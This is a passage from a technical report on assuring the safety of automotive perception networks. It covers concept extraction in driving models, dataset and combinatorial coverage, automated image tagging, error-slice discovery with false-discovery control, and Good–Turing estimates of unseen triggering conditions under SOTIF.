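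A maker could change the rule so that a box without parts counts as uncertain and a head without a box counts as a possible pedestrian. This would produce more false alarms, and the maker would have to measure how many. For future work, Feifel proposes a more thorough remedy, a network that assembles pedestrians from their detected parts. He expects this to help most with hidden people and dense crowds.

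Unusual pedestrians are a separate problem because training ignores some of them. The detection branch's loss excludes areas with sitting people and crowds so that they do not confuse the network, and training skips pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall. The network therefore gets no correction when it misses these people, and the four concepts cannot reveal the omission. A person lying in the road has the usual head, torso, arms and legs, but none of the concepts describes posture.

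### Concept layers in end-to-end driving models

Feifel's detector produces boxes that a tester can compare with the people in an image. But an end-to-end model may output only a planned path, so a manufacturer cannot measure how often it misses a pedestrian. Researchers have tried to recover concepts from such models by inserting a sparse autoencoder.

Inserting the autoencoder layer changes how the model drives. In Motzkus and Bernhard's study, the driving model GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, slightly lower with one of 256 units, and higher with one of 1,024 units. The maker has to test the version with the layer if the vehicle drives with it, or show that the layer's findings also apply to the original model if the layer is used only for analysis.

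Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three of the 256 units, which they chose for their influence on the model's scores for possible paths.

| Score (1 is best) | With all units | With three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions it would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

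The model drove more cautiously and made less progress than the original, but scored better overall. Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what the three units stand for, so the experiment shows that a small intervention can change driving behaviour but does not show whether the model has learned the right concepts.

Other findings are more useful for a hazard analysis. A unit for a car close ahead influenced GTRS's predicted score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at red lights. Engineers could test red lights with no car ahead, and red lights that the car ahead runs. The traffic-light score is highest when a scene contains no traffic light, so the model may predict perfect compliance when it fails to detect a light. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models predict violations instead. In a second model, iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change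 the units, which would undermine any safety argument that counted on information from that camera.

Gagvani and colleagues tested units more directly by editing their planner's camera images. Changing a green traffic light to red in one scene made the planned path stop instead of driving on, and adding a stop sign in another shortened the path. They also amplified individual units and measured how much harder the planner braked. For edits that should make a car stop, including added pedestrians, a unit's response to the edit and its effect on braking had the expected relationship in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so one quantity accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. A unit that responds strongly to a pedestrian may therefore have little effect on braking for one.

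The tests compared planned paths with recorded drives, so the planner's choices never affected what happened next. A small add-on trained to use the units to choose among the planner's candidate paths reduced the average position error by 3.44%. The same add-on achieved 80% of that gain with the original activations, so most of the useful information was available without the concept layer.

Some developers use language instead. Hint-AD, for example, connects a pretrained vision-language model to an existing driving network to produce captions and explanations. Gagvani and colleagues point out that such methods add outputs without identifying the internal features that the planner uses to choose a path. A caption might correctly mention a pedestrian while the car slows for another reason. A model can also encode a pedestrian but answer a question about it wrongly, as the probes of small vision-language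 models showed in some cases. Before citing a caption as evidence, a maker could remove the pedestrian from the image and check whether both the caption and the planned path change.

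## Concept coverage of data and tests

Concept coverage measures which listed concepts, or combinations of concepts, appear in the images that developers use to train or test a network. Unlike probes, attribution and bottlenecks, it usually requires only the images, so engineers can calculate it before training starts, and the result stays valid when the network changes.

Such a measurement fits naturally into ISO/PAS 8800, which includes completeness among its nine safety properties for datasets (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*). A complete dataset covers the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. For example, a dataset without night images is incomplete if the vehicle will drive at night.

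### Three ways to count

Suppose a list has three features: light (day, dusk or night), rain (no or yes) and sign damage (no or yes). A dataset D contains three images: an intact sign on a dry day, a damaged sign on a rainy day, and a damaged sign on a dry night.

The simplest count checks whether each listed value appears at all:

coverage = (listed values that appear in D) / (all listed values).

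The second count checks combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way combinatorial coverage as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of valid combinations of t values from different features, and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in D. Setting t to 1 gives the first count.

| Count | On the list | In the dataset | Coverage |
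|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Pairs | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Triples | 12 | 3 | 25% |

A dataset can contain rain and night but no rainy nights, a gap that shows up only when pairs and triples of concepts are counted. Software testers often test only combinations of a few parameters, because interactions between a few parameters cause most failures in conventional programs. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites this finding as a reason to apply combinatorial testing to machine learning.

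A variant compares test data T with training data D:

difference = |Tᵗ \ Dᵗ| / |Tᵗ|.

The difference is the share of the test set's combinations that the training set lacks. If the test set is one image of a damaged sign on a rainy night, it contains three pairs. The training images include two of them, so the difference is 1/3. A value of 0 means that every combination in the test set also appears in the training set.

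The third count uses the network's own concept space. Take m concept vectors from one layer and calculate each image's score along each vector, sᵢ(x) = vᵢ · a(x). Then divide the range of each score on the training images into k sections:

coverage = (sections that at least one image in D reaches) / (k × m).

This adapts k-multisection neuron coverage, a measure for single neurons described in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026). Thirty concepts with ten sections each give 300 sections and 43,500 pairs of sections from different concepts. Some of these pairs may be impossible, but engineers cannot easily tell which, because the sections are not described in terms of roads and weather. A related method, Input Domain Coverage, trains a separate network to compress images into a few features, then counts combinations of those features.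 Its results correlated strongly with fault detection, and they do not change when the maker retrains the perception component.

### Code, neurons and concepts

A single photograph executes every statement in a typical perception network, so the structural coverage that ISO 26262 recommends for ordinary software is almost useless here. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. For a set of tests T, N neurons and a threshold θ,

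neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds θ for at least one input in T) / N.

Ten random inputs achieved 100% code coverage on every network in the study but never more than 34% neuron coverage. Neuron coverage can distinguish a small test set from a large one, but an inactive neuron, unlike a statement in ordinary code, corresponds to no requirement. An empty cell for "night and rain" is more useful because it shows engineers which images to collect.

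The evidence that neuron coverage predicts faults is weak. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys 19 empirical studies. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the share of natural images that a network misclassifies. Yan and colleagues varied the share of adversarial images in test sets of constant size. Error detection did not correlate with coverage based on neuron outputs, but it did correlate with surprise coverage, which measures how far a test's activations lie from those of the training data.

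*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) drew 60 random subsets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 test images, and treated each group of similar misclassified images as one fault. Most correlations between faults and the seven coverage criteria were not significant. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, neuron coverage correlated with faults in subsets of 400 and 1,000 images, at 0.29 and 0.27, but not in the smaller subsets. A measure of how much the images in a subset differ from one another did better, correlating with faults at 0.25 to 0.39 on four of the networks.

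Tests generated to raise neuron coverage may still find errors that other tests miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that gradient-based attacks are more effective overall than the coverage-driven method, but retraining on them did not repair the defects that method had uncovered.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A test set of only extreme cases may reveal many faults but cover little. They also argue that adding a test must never lower a coverage measure, that the order of the tests must not affect it, and that it must have a known maximum. One recent criterion fails the first requirement because it relies on the variance of neuron outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding tests with outputs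 of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

Counting listed combinations meets all three conditions as long as the list stays fixed, but shortening the list can raise coverage without any new images. In the example, deleting "dusk" raises pair coverage from 56% to 75%. An assessor therefore has to review the list before the percentage, and ask for a reason whenever the maker has removed an item.

Evidence that combinatorial coverage predicts performance is thin and mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* reports an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model, while *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the dataset. These results come from benchmark data, and none of the studies compares coverage with failures on the road.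 A manufacturer with a fleet could check whether the detector fails more often per encounter in conditions missing from the test set than in conditions it contained.

### Where the list comes from

Work on concept coverage usually starts from a standard taxonomy of the operational design domain (ODD). The British specification BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) both arrange the properties of a driving environment in a tree, from broad headings down to specific conditions. The headings cover fixed elements such as road type and signs, changing conditions such as weather and light, and moving elements such as pedestrians. ASAM OpenODD, a project of the automotive standards association ASAM, aims to define a format that lets computers read and compare ODD descriptions.

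A general taxonomy may be too coarse for a camera. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Volkswagen and elsewhere, extends part of ISO 34503 with concepts from the researchers' own development work. The resulting list has 232 entries: 96 for scenery, 55 for road markings, 27 for signs, 12 for weather and 42 for what the study calls trigger conditions, such as a sign that is hard to read. Unlike SOTIF's triggering conditions, these describe only the environment, whether or not a particular system fails there.

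Domain analysis adapts the list to one vehicle and one network. Hawkins recommends examining the operating environment and using simulation, altered images or laboratory tests to find variations the network handles badly. The list should also include the vehicle itself, because most public datasets come from passenger cars and a network trained on them may work less well from a different viewpoint. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) therefore extends a six-layer model, which mostly describes the world outside the vehicle, to include the vehicle. The paper compares the ODD that a planned function needs with the conditions in existing datasets and uses the gaps to plan new recordings. Some elements are hard to check this way because the datasets do not record them.

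Engineers can also extract concepts from the network. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might contain a unit for wet road surfaces that reflect headlights, a concept that no taxonomy lists. A list of extracted concepts includes only what the network has learned to distinguish, so it can omit a condition that the network ignores. The list also changes when the network is retrained.

*SeFaR* (2026) combines both sources. Its list is a hierarchy that engineers can extend with their own knowledge, and it allows for features that nobody has specified. One example requirement is that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 m ahead in the same lane. A generative image model produces variations of a scene in which this requirement still applies, and another model answers questions about the images that cause failures. The next round changes only the vehicle's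 colour or only its type to narrow down the cause. Every failure yields a concept and a set of test images, but engineers still need to confirm that the generated images are realistic.

### How many images the stop-sign list needs

Hawkins's stop-sign example uses a deliberately simplified list of six features.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
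| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

One of his data requirements calls for samples of "each viable combination" of these features. The features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 possible combinations of values, but only 183 pairs of values from two different features. Three pairs of features have 4 × 4 combinations each, nine have 4 × 3 and three have 3 × 3, which makes 48 + 108 + 27 = 183. The dataset has 43 classes of sign, and a maker may want the same coverage for every class.

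| The data must contain every | For one class | For 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 21 | 903 |
| Pair | 183 | 7,869 |
| Triple | 847 | 36,421 |
| Full combination | 1,728 | 74,304 |

Each image shows one class, 15 pairs and one full combination. About twenty well-chosen images of a stop sign could therefore contain all 183 pairs, but covering every full combination would take at least 1,728. The dataset has roughly 52,000 images, so even if each showed a different combination of class and conditions, they would cover only 70% of the 74,304 cells. The fifth that Hawkins sets aside for internal testing could cover at most 14%. Images from ordinary driving would cover far fewer cells, because most show an undamaged sign in decent weather.

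Counting only viable combinations reduces these totals. If darkness rules out sun glare, 432 of the 1,728 combinations disappear. The remaining 1,296 still require 55,728 cells for 43 classes, slightly more than the number of images in the dataset. But oncoming headlights also cause glare, mainly in the dark. Whether a combination is impossible or merely rare is a judgement, so the safety case should record the reason for each deletion.

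Hawkins reports that too few images show high rain, a shortfall in a single value. In his example, the developers fill this gap with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. Counting images for each value separately would miss gaps in combinations, such as a lack of half-hidden signs in high rain. For the verification set, he adds combinations that domain experts consider hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. Covering all pairs of values and then choosing larger combinations by danger seems more realistic than covering every possible combination.

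One image per cell also provides very little evidence of performance. To claim with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of signs in some condition, engineers need 59 representative images of that condition with no misses. Testing all 1,728 combinations for the stop sign alone would take 101,952 images. About 1,200 well-chosen images would be enough to test every pair, but the claim for each pair would then be an average over the other conditions in those images.

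### Tagging images automatically

Engineers need concept labels for each image before they can count how often each concept appears. Labeling six concepts in 52,000 images requires 312,000 labels. Ünal and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could label concepts without special training. They collected ten images for each of their 232 concepts and measured recall, the share of images for which the model named the right concept.

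The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o's recall was 0.40 when it was given the whole list of concepts at once. Dividing the list among five prompts, each for one kind of concept, raised recall to 0.59, and adding definitions and step-by-step criteria raised it to 0.73. The best-scoring prompts used about 24,000 tokens of text per image, compared with 1,400 for the plain list. Telling the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 0.36.

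With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73 overall and 0.69 for weather. Molmo, a smaller open model, reached 0.45 overall and 0.26 for the trigger conditions. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But the researchers picked each image by hand to show its concept clearly, mostly in daylight, which makes the task easier than tagging ordinary recordings.

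Each image had only one label, so this test could not measure false tags. A second test measured them on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs with coarser and more common categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled objects, and 18% of its tags were false. Gemini found 98%, but 29% of its tags were false.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for an onboard sensor, but that the models could help with offline work in which people catch the remaining errors. Measuring coverage is such a task, and there a false tag does more harm than a missed one. If a tagger recognises each of two conditions 73% of the time, independently, it recognises the pair in 53% of the images that show it. With five such images, it has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. But if none of 52,000 images shows a damaged sign in fog and the tagger wrongly reports one in every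 10,000 images, it will report about five. The chance that it reports none is below 1%, so the dataset will almost certainly appear to cover a combination it lacks.

The remedy takes little work when the list is short, because a person has to confirm only one image per cell, or 183 images for all the pairs in the stop-sign list. If the person rejects an image, they check the next one with the same tags. A cell with no confirmed image counts as empty.

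### Complete, representative or neither

A dataset can contain every combination in the ODD and still give a misleading error rate. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a paper on aviation, distinguishes completeness (whether the data span those combinations) from representativeness (whether the combinations occur in the right proportions). EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects both, and the paper finds no comprehensive process in the literature that delivers them together.

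The detector that misses 10% of signs in low sun and 0.1% otherwise misses about 0.3% of signs on the road. If half the test images show low sun, its raw miss rate in the test is about 5%. Engineers can use one dataset for both purposes if they calculate the miss rate in each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs on the road, but they need a separate source for those frequencies.

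Images can also fill cells without adding much evidence. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues warn against splitting successive video frames between training and test data. If the only test image of a damaged sign in fog comes from the same drive as a training image, the cell counts as covered even though the network has already trained on a very similar image.

With these conditions met, concept coverage can support only the claim that a dataset is complete with respect to a stated list, or that the tests have exercised every pair on it. A maker could reach 100% on Hawkins's list and still have none of the left-hand signs usual in Britain in any of the 74,304 cells, because the side of the road is not among the six features. The data could also miss variation within a value, since "dark" includes both a lit high street and an unlit lane. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories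 for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) raises this objection to tag-based coverage, which depends on expert knowledge and cannot detect scenarios outside the tags.

Measuring how much of the recorded data the list covers is a partial check on whether the list is complete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two types of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for testing automated vehicles. One measures how much of the ODD the recorded data cover, and the other measures how much of the recorded data the scenario catalogue covers. If the catalogue covers 960 of 1,000 recorded kilometres, people can review the other 40 and add the missing scenarios. This finds omissions only in what the cars have recorded. Estimating what they have not yet recorded requires statistical methods.

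The source of the images therefore matters as much as the count. Abrecht and colleagues recommend using the ODD to plan where and when to record, so that real drives bring in details that nobody specified. Adding generated rain to a street already in the dataset fills the cell for high rain, but the street, the sign and the camera angle stay the same.

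## Triggering conditions and unknown unsafe scenarios

Concept coverage measures which listed conditions a test set contains, but not which of them make the network fail. The evidence of failure is in the test log, as images in which the detector missed a sign or reported one that was not there. Under SOTIF, engineers need to identify triggering conditions, which they can name, count and test. Concepts offer a way to name these conditions from the failure images.

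### From raw errors to a named condition

Engineers collect the perception system's errors, describe them by concept, and look for concepts or combinations of concepts that occur unusually often among them. They also have to describe the correctly handled images, because a concept that appears in half the errors is unremarkable if it appears in half of all images. They then change only the suspected concept or combination to see whether the errors change too.

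Suppose the roadwork detector misses 200 signs in 10,000 test images, or 2%. The concept "wet road" applies to 1,000 of the images, and 80 of the misses are among them. The miss rate is therefore 8% inside the group and 1.3% outside it. Adding the concept "low sun" splits the images further:

| Road and light | Images | Missed signs | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, low sun | 200 | 60 | 30% |
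| Wet, no low sun | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Dry, low sun | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Dry, no low sun | 8,700 | 111 | 1.3% |

Each concept alone roughly doubles the miss rate, so an engineer might expect a rate of about 6% when both are present. The actual rate is 30%, perhaps because the wet surface reflects the sun into the camera. An engineer who looked only at single concepts would have recorded "wet road" as the triggering condition and wasted effort on rainy days without sun.

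The table shows only an association. The 200 images may come from a few winter drives on which road dirt also covered the signs. To separate these explanations, engineers can take the same 200 scenes and dry the road, by editing the images or in a simulator, while leaving the sun, sign and camera as they were. Suppose they get this result:

| | Found when dry | Missed when dry |
|---|---|---|
| Found when wet | 137 | 3 |
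| Missed when wet | 55 | 5 |

Drying the road removes 55 of the 60 misses and causes 3 new ones. If the water made no difference, the 58 changed results would split about evenly between removed and new misses. If most of the 60 misses had remained, the wet road would not have been the cause, and the engineers would have looked at the dirt next.

This check has the same weaknesses as other tests on edited or rendered images, so driving towards a real sign a few times on a wet test track in low sun would help to confirm or refute its result.

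The maker then has a named condition with a failure rate, which fits the rest of a SOTIF analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a cause tree that breaks a hazard into root causes and traces each one to triggering events and a class of scenarios. Each class gets its own validation target, such as a required coverage and statistical confidence. "Low sun on a wet road" could be an end point of the tree.

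### Programs that search for error groups

The engineer in the example already had the two relevant concepts in mind. With hundreds of concepts, nobody can check every combination by hand, so researchers have written programs that search for groups of images with a shared property and a high error rate. They usually call such a group an "error slice".

One approach clusters the images first and names the clusters afterwards. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that places images and written descriptions in the same activation space. *Domino* clusters the images by their position in this space and by the tested network's errors, then picks the description closest to each cluster. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for validating vision models, also clusters by each object's surroundings. In one example, a close crop of an error shows only barrels, but a wider crop shows that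 they are in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably caused the error.

The opposite approach tags every image first, then searches the tags for combinations with many errors. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that this order keeps the groups coherent, because every group has a description from the start.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces tags with whole sentences. A language model writes hypotheses about what might be difficult, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" would not record what hides the bicycle. A vision-language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits the sentence, and the program keeps the hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

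### How many known error groups they find

To measure how well a method finds a network's weaknesses, researchers need networks whose weaknesses they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues assembled 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a network did badly on a known group, for example because the group was rare in training or because many of its labels were wrong. Their method, Domino, found the group in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in less than a quarter. Domino also gave the group's exact name in 35% of the settings.

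In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted weaknesses by mislabelling chosen groups of training images, such as all pictures of elephants with people. They used drawings of simple shapes and photographs from COCO. Each blindspot discovery method could report up to ten groups for the drawings.

| Method | Planted groups found, drawings | Planted groups found, photographs | False groups among those reported, drawings |
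|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 7% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 2% |

The photographs were harder even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed the criterion for them, requiring at least 50% of a reported group to lie within the planted one, compared with 80% for the drawings. The false-group figures are also favourable to the methods because they leave out every network for which a method found nothing. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate these figures for photographs because a network may have real weaknesses that nobody planted.

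Many of the failures occurred because a method merged two planted groups into one. The methods also did worse when a network had several weaknesses, and most did worse when a weakness depended on more features. A perception component will have many weaknesses, and the rare combinations of conditions that matter most for SOTIF are specific. A method could put "low sun on a wet road" and "sign half hidden by a lorry" in one cluster that no engineer can name.

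Zhang and colleagues used real errors instead. They ran four detectors on about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the driving dataset KITTI, and three researchers defined 21 groups of detection errors. For each group, they measured what share of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to it. Their method reached 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2, and did better on missed objects (79%) than on false detections (64%). However, they replaced every error outside the defined groups with the correct answer, so the test, unlike a manufacturer's own log, contains only errors that somebody had already explained.

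In their experiments, hypotheses that the language model wrote from general knowledge reached 62% on their own, while hypotheses drawn from the images reached 21%. Most of the success thus depends on difficulties that people have already written about, so the method is more useful for completing a list of known conditions than for finding new ones.

### Error groups in driving data

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) starts from concepts in a description of the operational design domain (ODD), such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and occlusion. CLIP, an image-and-text network, assigns tags for these concepts. A search program then ranks the data subsets defined by each tag and pair of tags by error rate and size. The researchers applied this method to three published networks, leaving out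 pedestrians who occupied few pixels.

| Network and dataset | Average error | Worst of the top five groups | Error in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | 14.2% of pedestrians | 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | 9.2% of pedestrians | 10.5% |
| Panoptic FCN, RailSem19 | Unclear | 8.1% of pedestrians | 100% |

Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the groups for the first two networks, and age recurred in the groups for the third. The third network's average is unclear because the two groups reported for it imply different values, 54% and 64%. An assessor would have to resolve this discrepancy before using the figure of 100%.

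These error rates include a correction for wrong tags. Let a be the error rate among images with a tag and b the rate among images without it. Let p be the share of tagged images that truly have the property, and q the share of untagged images that truly lack it. The corrected error rate for the property is

(a · q − b · (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1).

If a tagger for "damaged sign" gives a = 12%, b = 2%, p = 0.6 and q = 0.99, the corrected rate is (0.1188 − 0.008) / 0.59, or about 19%. The uncorrected 12% is too low because four in ten of the tagged signs are intact. In a test on portraits with known properties, a classifier failed on 69% of women wearing hats. The rate computed from the tags alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with hats and no beards, the corrected rate was 69%, above the true rate of 51%. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimates the safer mistake.

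The correction assumes that the tagger's mistakes are independent of the tested network's, which the experiments by Gannamaneni and colleagues did not always confirm. For example, a dirty sign in fog is hard for both. They also estimated p and q from only 60 samples per tag. In Cityscapes, only 55% of the pedestrians whom CLIP tagged as dark-skinned actually were, so a group defined by that tag could reflect dark clothes, poor light or the tagger itself. A maker would have to vary skin colour in otherwise identical scenes before naming it as the cause of a weakness. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a small group may show correlation without causation, and suggest a root-cause analysis of the weaknesses found.

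Researchers have also searched BDD100K without tags. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares its groups of pedestrian errors with those found by Spotlight and reports that its own are consistently coherent. For the driving images, the paper shows random samples from each group, and readers have to judge their coherence by eye.

### False discoveries

A search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, HiBug2 produced 3,666 groups: 183 single tags, 713 pairs and 2,770 triples. If the detector's error rate were the same everywhere and engineers tested each group at the usual 5% level, about 183 of the 3,666 would appear worse than the rest.

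The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the groups that engineers keep. For each of m groups, they calculate a p-value, which is the probability of an error rate at least this high if the group were no worse than the others. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank k with k × 0.05 / m. They keep every group up to the last rank that meets its limit. Here m is 5:

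| Rank | p-value | Limit | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Testing each group separately at 5% would have kept the fourth as well. The difference grows with the number of groups. If a detector misses 2% of signs overall and 2 of the 10 signs in one group, that group's p-value is about 0.016. Among 3,666 groups, it would pass only if more than a thousand others passed too. The group of 200 images with 60 misses passes easily.

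Shorter lists of candidates also help. Zhang and colleagues' method produced 102 groups, of which 74% matched a group that the experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. An engineer would have about 27 irrelevant groups to discard instead of more than 2,300. The comparison may favor the shorter list, because the language model that judged the matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the hypotheses. The main test in Zhang and colleagues' method may also produce false discoveries, because it takes the steepest rise in errors over many ranges of scores, and a steep rise could occur in one of them by chance. A version based on rank correlation worked about as well and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

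Even when a group is genuine, its error rate can be exaggerated. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A search program that returns only the missed 10% would make the network appear to fail on every zebra photographed with people. Engineers should therefore use one set of images to find a group and another to measure its error rate. Once they have named the group, they can collect new images that fit the name and count the errors.

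### Three kinds of unknown

SOTIF groups all unidentified hazardous scenarios into one area, but scenarios can be unknown for different reasons, and whether evidence about concepts can help depends on the reason.

| What nobody has identified | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of listed concepts | Low sun on a wet road | Tests of pairs, searches over combinations |
| The harm caused by a listed concept | Advertising trailers, listed as scenery, that the detector takes for signs | Error-group searches, concept attribution |
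| A circumstance without a concept | Flickering LED signs, before anyone noticed that a camera can catch them in a dark phase | Clusters of unexplained errors, reports from the road |

Evidence about concepts is best suited to unlisted combinations of listed concepts, because engineers can generate them from the list. The main obstacle is the number of combinations to test. Ünal and colleagues' list of 232 concepts yields 26,796 pairs and more than two million triples. Some are impossible, but a maker can still test only a selection of the triples. An error-group search doesn't require engineers to select combinations in advance, but it can only evaluate those that appear in the data. *HiBug2* therefore also tries to predict errors beyond the validation set.

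These methods can also identify a listed concept that nobody has linked to harm. A search covers every tag, so engineers need not suspect advertising trailers beforehand. Concept attribution may even reveal a potential problem before any error occurs. For example, if it shows that a detector relies on cones, engineers would test it on signs without them. Neither method works if the images contain no trailers or the tagger cannot recognise them.

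If a circumstance has no concept, a search by tags gives it no name or a misleading one. A missed LED sign might carry the tags "night" and "motorway", and the search would wrongly attribute the miss to night. Gannamaneni and colleagues concede that their method finds weaknesses only along the listed dimensions, and that methods without tags could find new ones. In their comparison on portraits, however, the top group from Domino, a method without tags, contained 64% of the classifier's misses, making the group too broad to act on.

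Engineers could still set aside the errors that known conditions explain, cluster the rest, and look through each cluster for something the images share. Unnamed units of a sparse autoencoder could serve the same purpose. Both methods depend on activations that distinguish the new circumstance, and a network that registers a dark LED sign as an empty gantry may not produce them. Once a person recognises and names the circumstance, engineers can add it to the list of known conditions and test it like any other. The person discovers it by examining the errors, and concepts only help to remove the errors already explained.

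### Estimating the unseen remainder

The failures a manufacturer has recorded give some information about how many triggering conditions it has not yet found. Suppose a fleet has recorded 500 perception failures in ordinary driving, and engineers have sorted them by triggering condition. Some conditions account for dozens of failures, and 12 account for one each. If many conditions have appeared only once, others have probably not appeared yet.

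Alan Turing turned this idea into an estimate during his wartime work on codes, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

P(next failure has a new type) ≈ N₁ / n,

where n is the number of failures and N₁ the number of types seen exactly once. Here it gives 12 / 500, or 2.4%.

A type that makes up a share p of all failures appears exactly once among n failures with probability n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. It first appears in the nth failure with probability p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is n times smaller. Summing over all types, seen and unseen, shows that the expected number of types seen exactly once is n times the probability that the nth failure is of a new type.

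If the 500 failures came from 5 million kilometres, the fleet can expect a failure of a new type about every 417,000 km. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 types that appeared once. If another five types appeared twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 4.2% for the probability that the next failure is of a new type.

The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort the failures. Suppose four of the 12 conditions seen only once are unusual forms of glare, such as the sun reflected by a chrome tanker. If the concept list has only "glare", those four failures are counted in that larger category, so N₁ falls to 8 and the estimate to 1.6%. If six more are counted under "sign partly hidden", N₁ falls to 2 and the estimate to 0.4%. The road conditions are the same in each case, and the car will still meet forms of glare that nobody has seen.

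Merging failure types can lower the estimate but never raise it, because combining types cannot create a new type with only one example. A maker with a list of four broad categories would almost certainly report a remainder of zero. Splitting types too finely raises the estimate. No two failures are identical in every detail, so giving each failure its own type would produce an estimate of 100%.

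An assessor therefore needs to see the rule for splitting conditions as well as the result. One sensible rule is to separate two conditions if a remedy for one does not fix the other, or if experiments that change one concept at a time give clearly different failure rates. Failures that fit no concept should not be grouped in an "other" category, because that would hide conditions the estimate is meant to count. A person has to review each of these failures and decide which belong together.

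Even with a careful list, the estimate assumes that future failures come from the same mix as past ones. A new country, a first winter or a retrained network changes the mix. Abrecht and colleagues point out that changes in the world do too. A camera's images can also change as its sensor ages. The 500 failures have to come from ordinary driving, because a test set that engineers filled with rare combinations has a different mix. The count also leaves out failures that nobody notices. A car that misses a sign produces no error message, so another sensor or a map has to reveal the miss.

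Finally, the estimate counts failures without weighting them by severity. Abrecht and colleagues note that rare, severe events can affect safety as much as frequent, less severe ones. The unseen 2.4% could include most of the fatal cases, and neither the concept list nor the count would show it.

### Causal models of the operating environment

A competing approach starts from the environment. Instead of searching errors for patterns, engineers write down how conditions on the road cause one another and how they affect the car. A structural causal model consists of variables and an equation for each, which calculates its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. A very small one for the roadwork sign might be

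glare = f(sun height, wet road, u₁)

missed sign = g(glare, dirt on the sign, u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ stand for everything the model leaves out.

The model allows engineers to calculate what would happen if they changed a condition, which can differ from what they observe when the condition occurs. Suppose half of all encounters with signs are in winter, when 80% of roads are wet, and half in summer, when 20% are. The detector misses 5% of signs in winter because they are dirty and 1% in summer, and water makes no difference. In the recorded data, it misses 4.2% of signs on wet roads and 1.8% on dry ones, so an error-group search would report "wet road". To calculate the effect of wetting every road, the model weights the seasons by their real shares:

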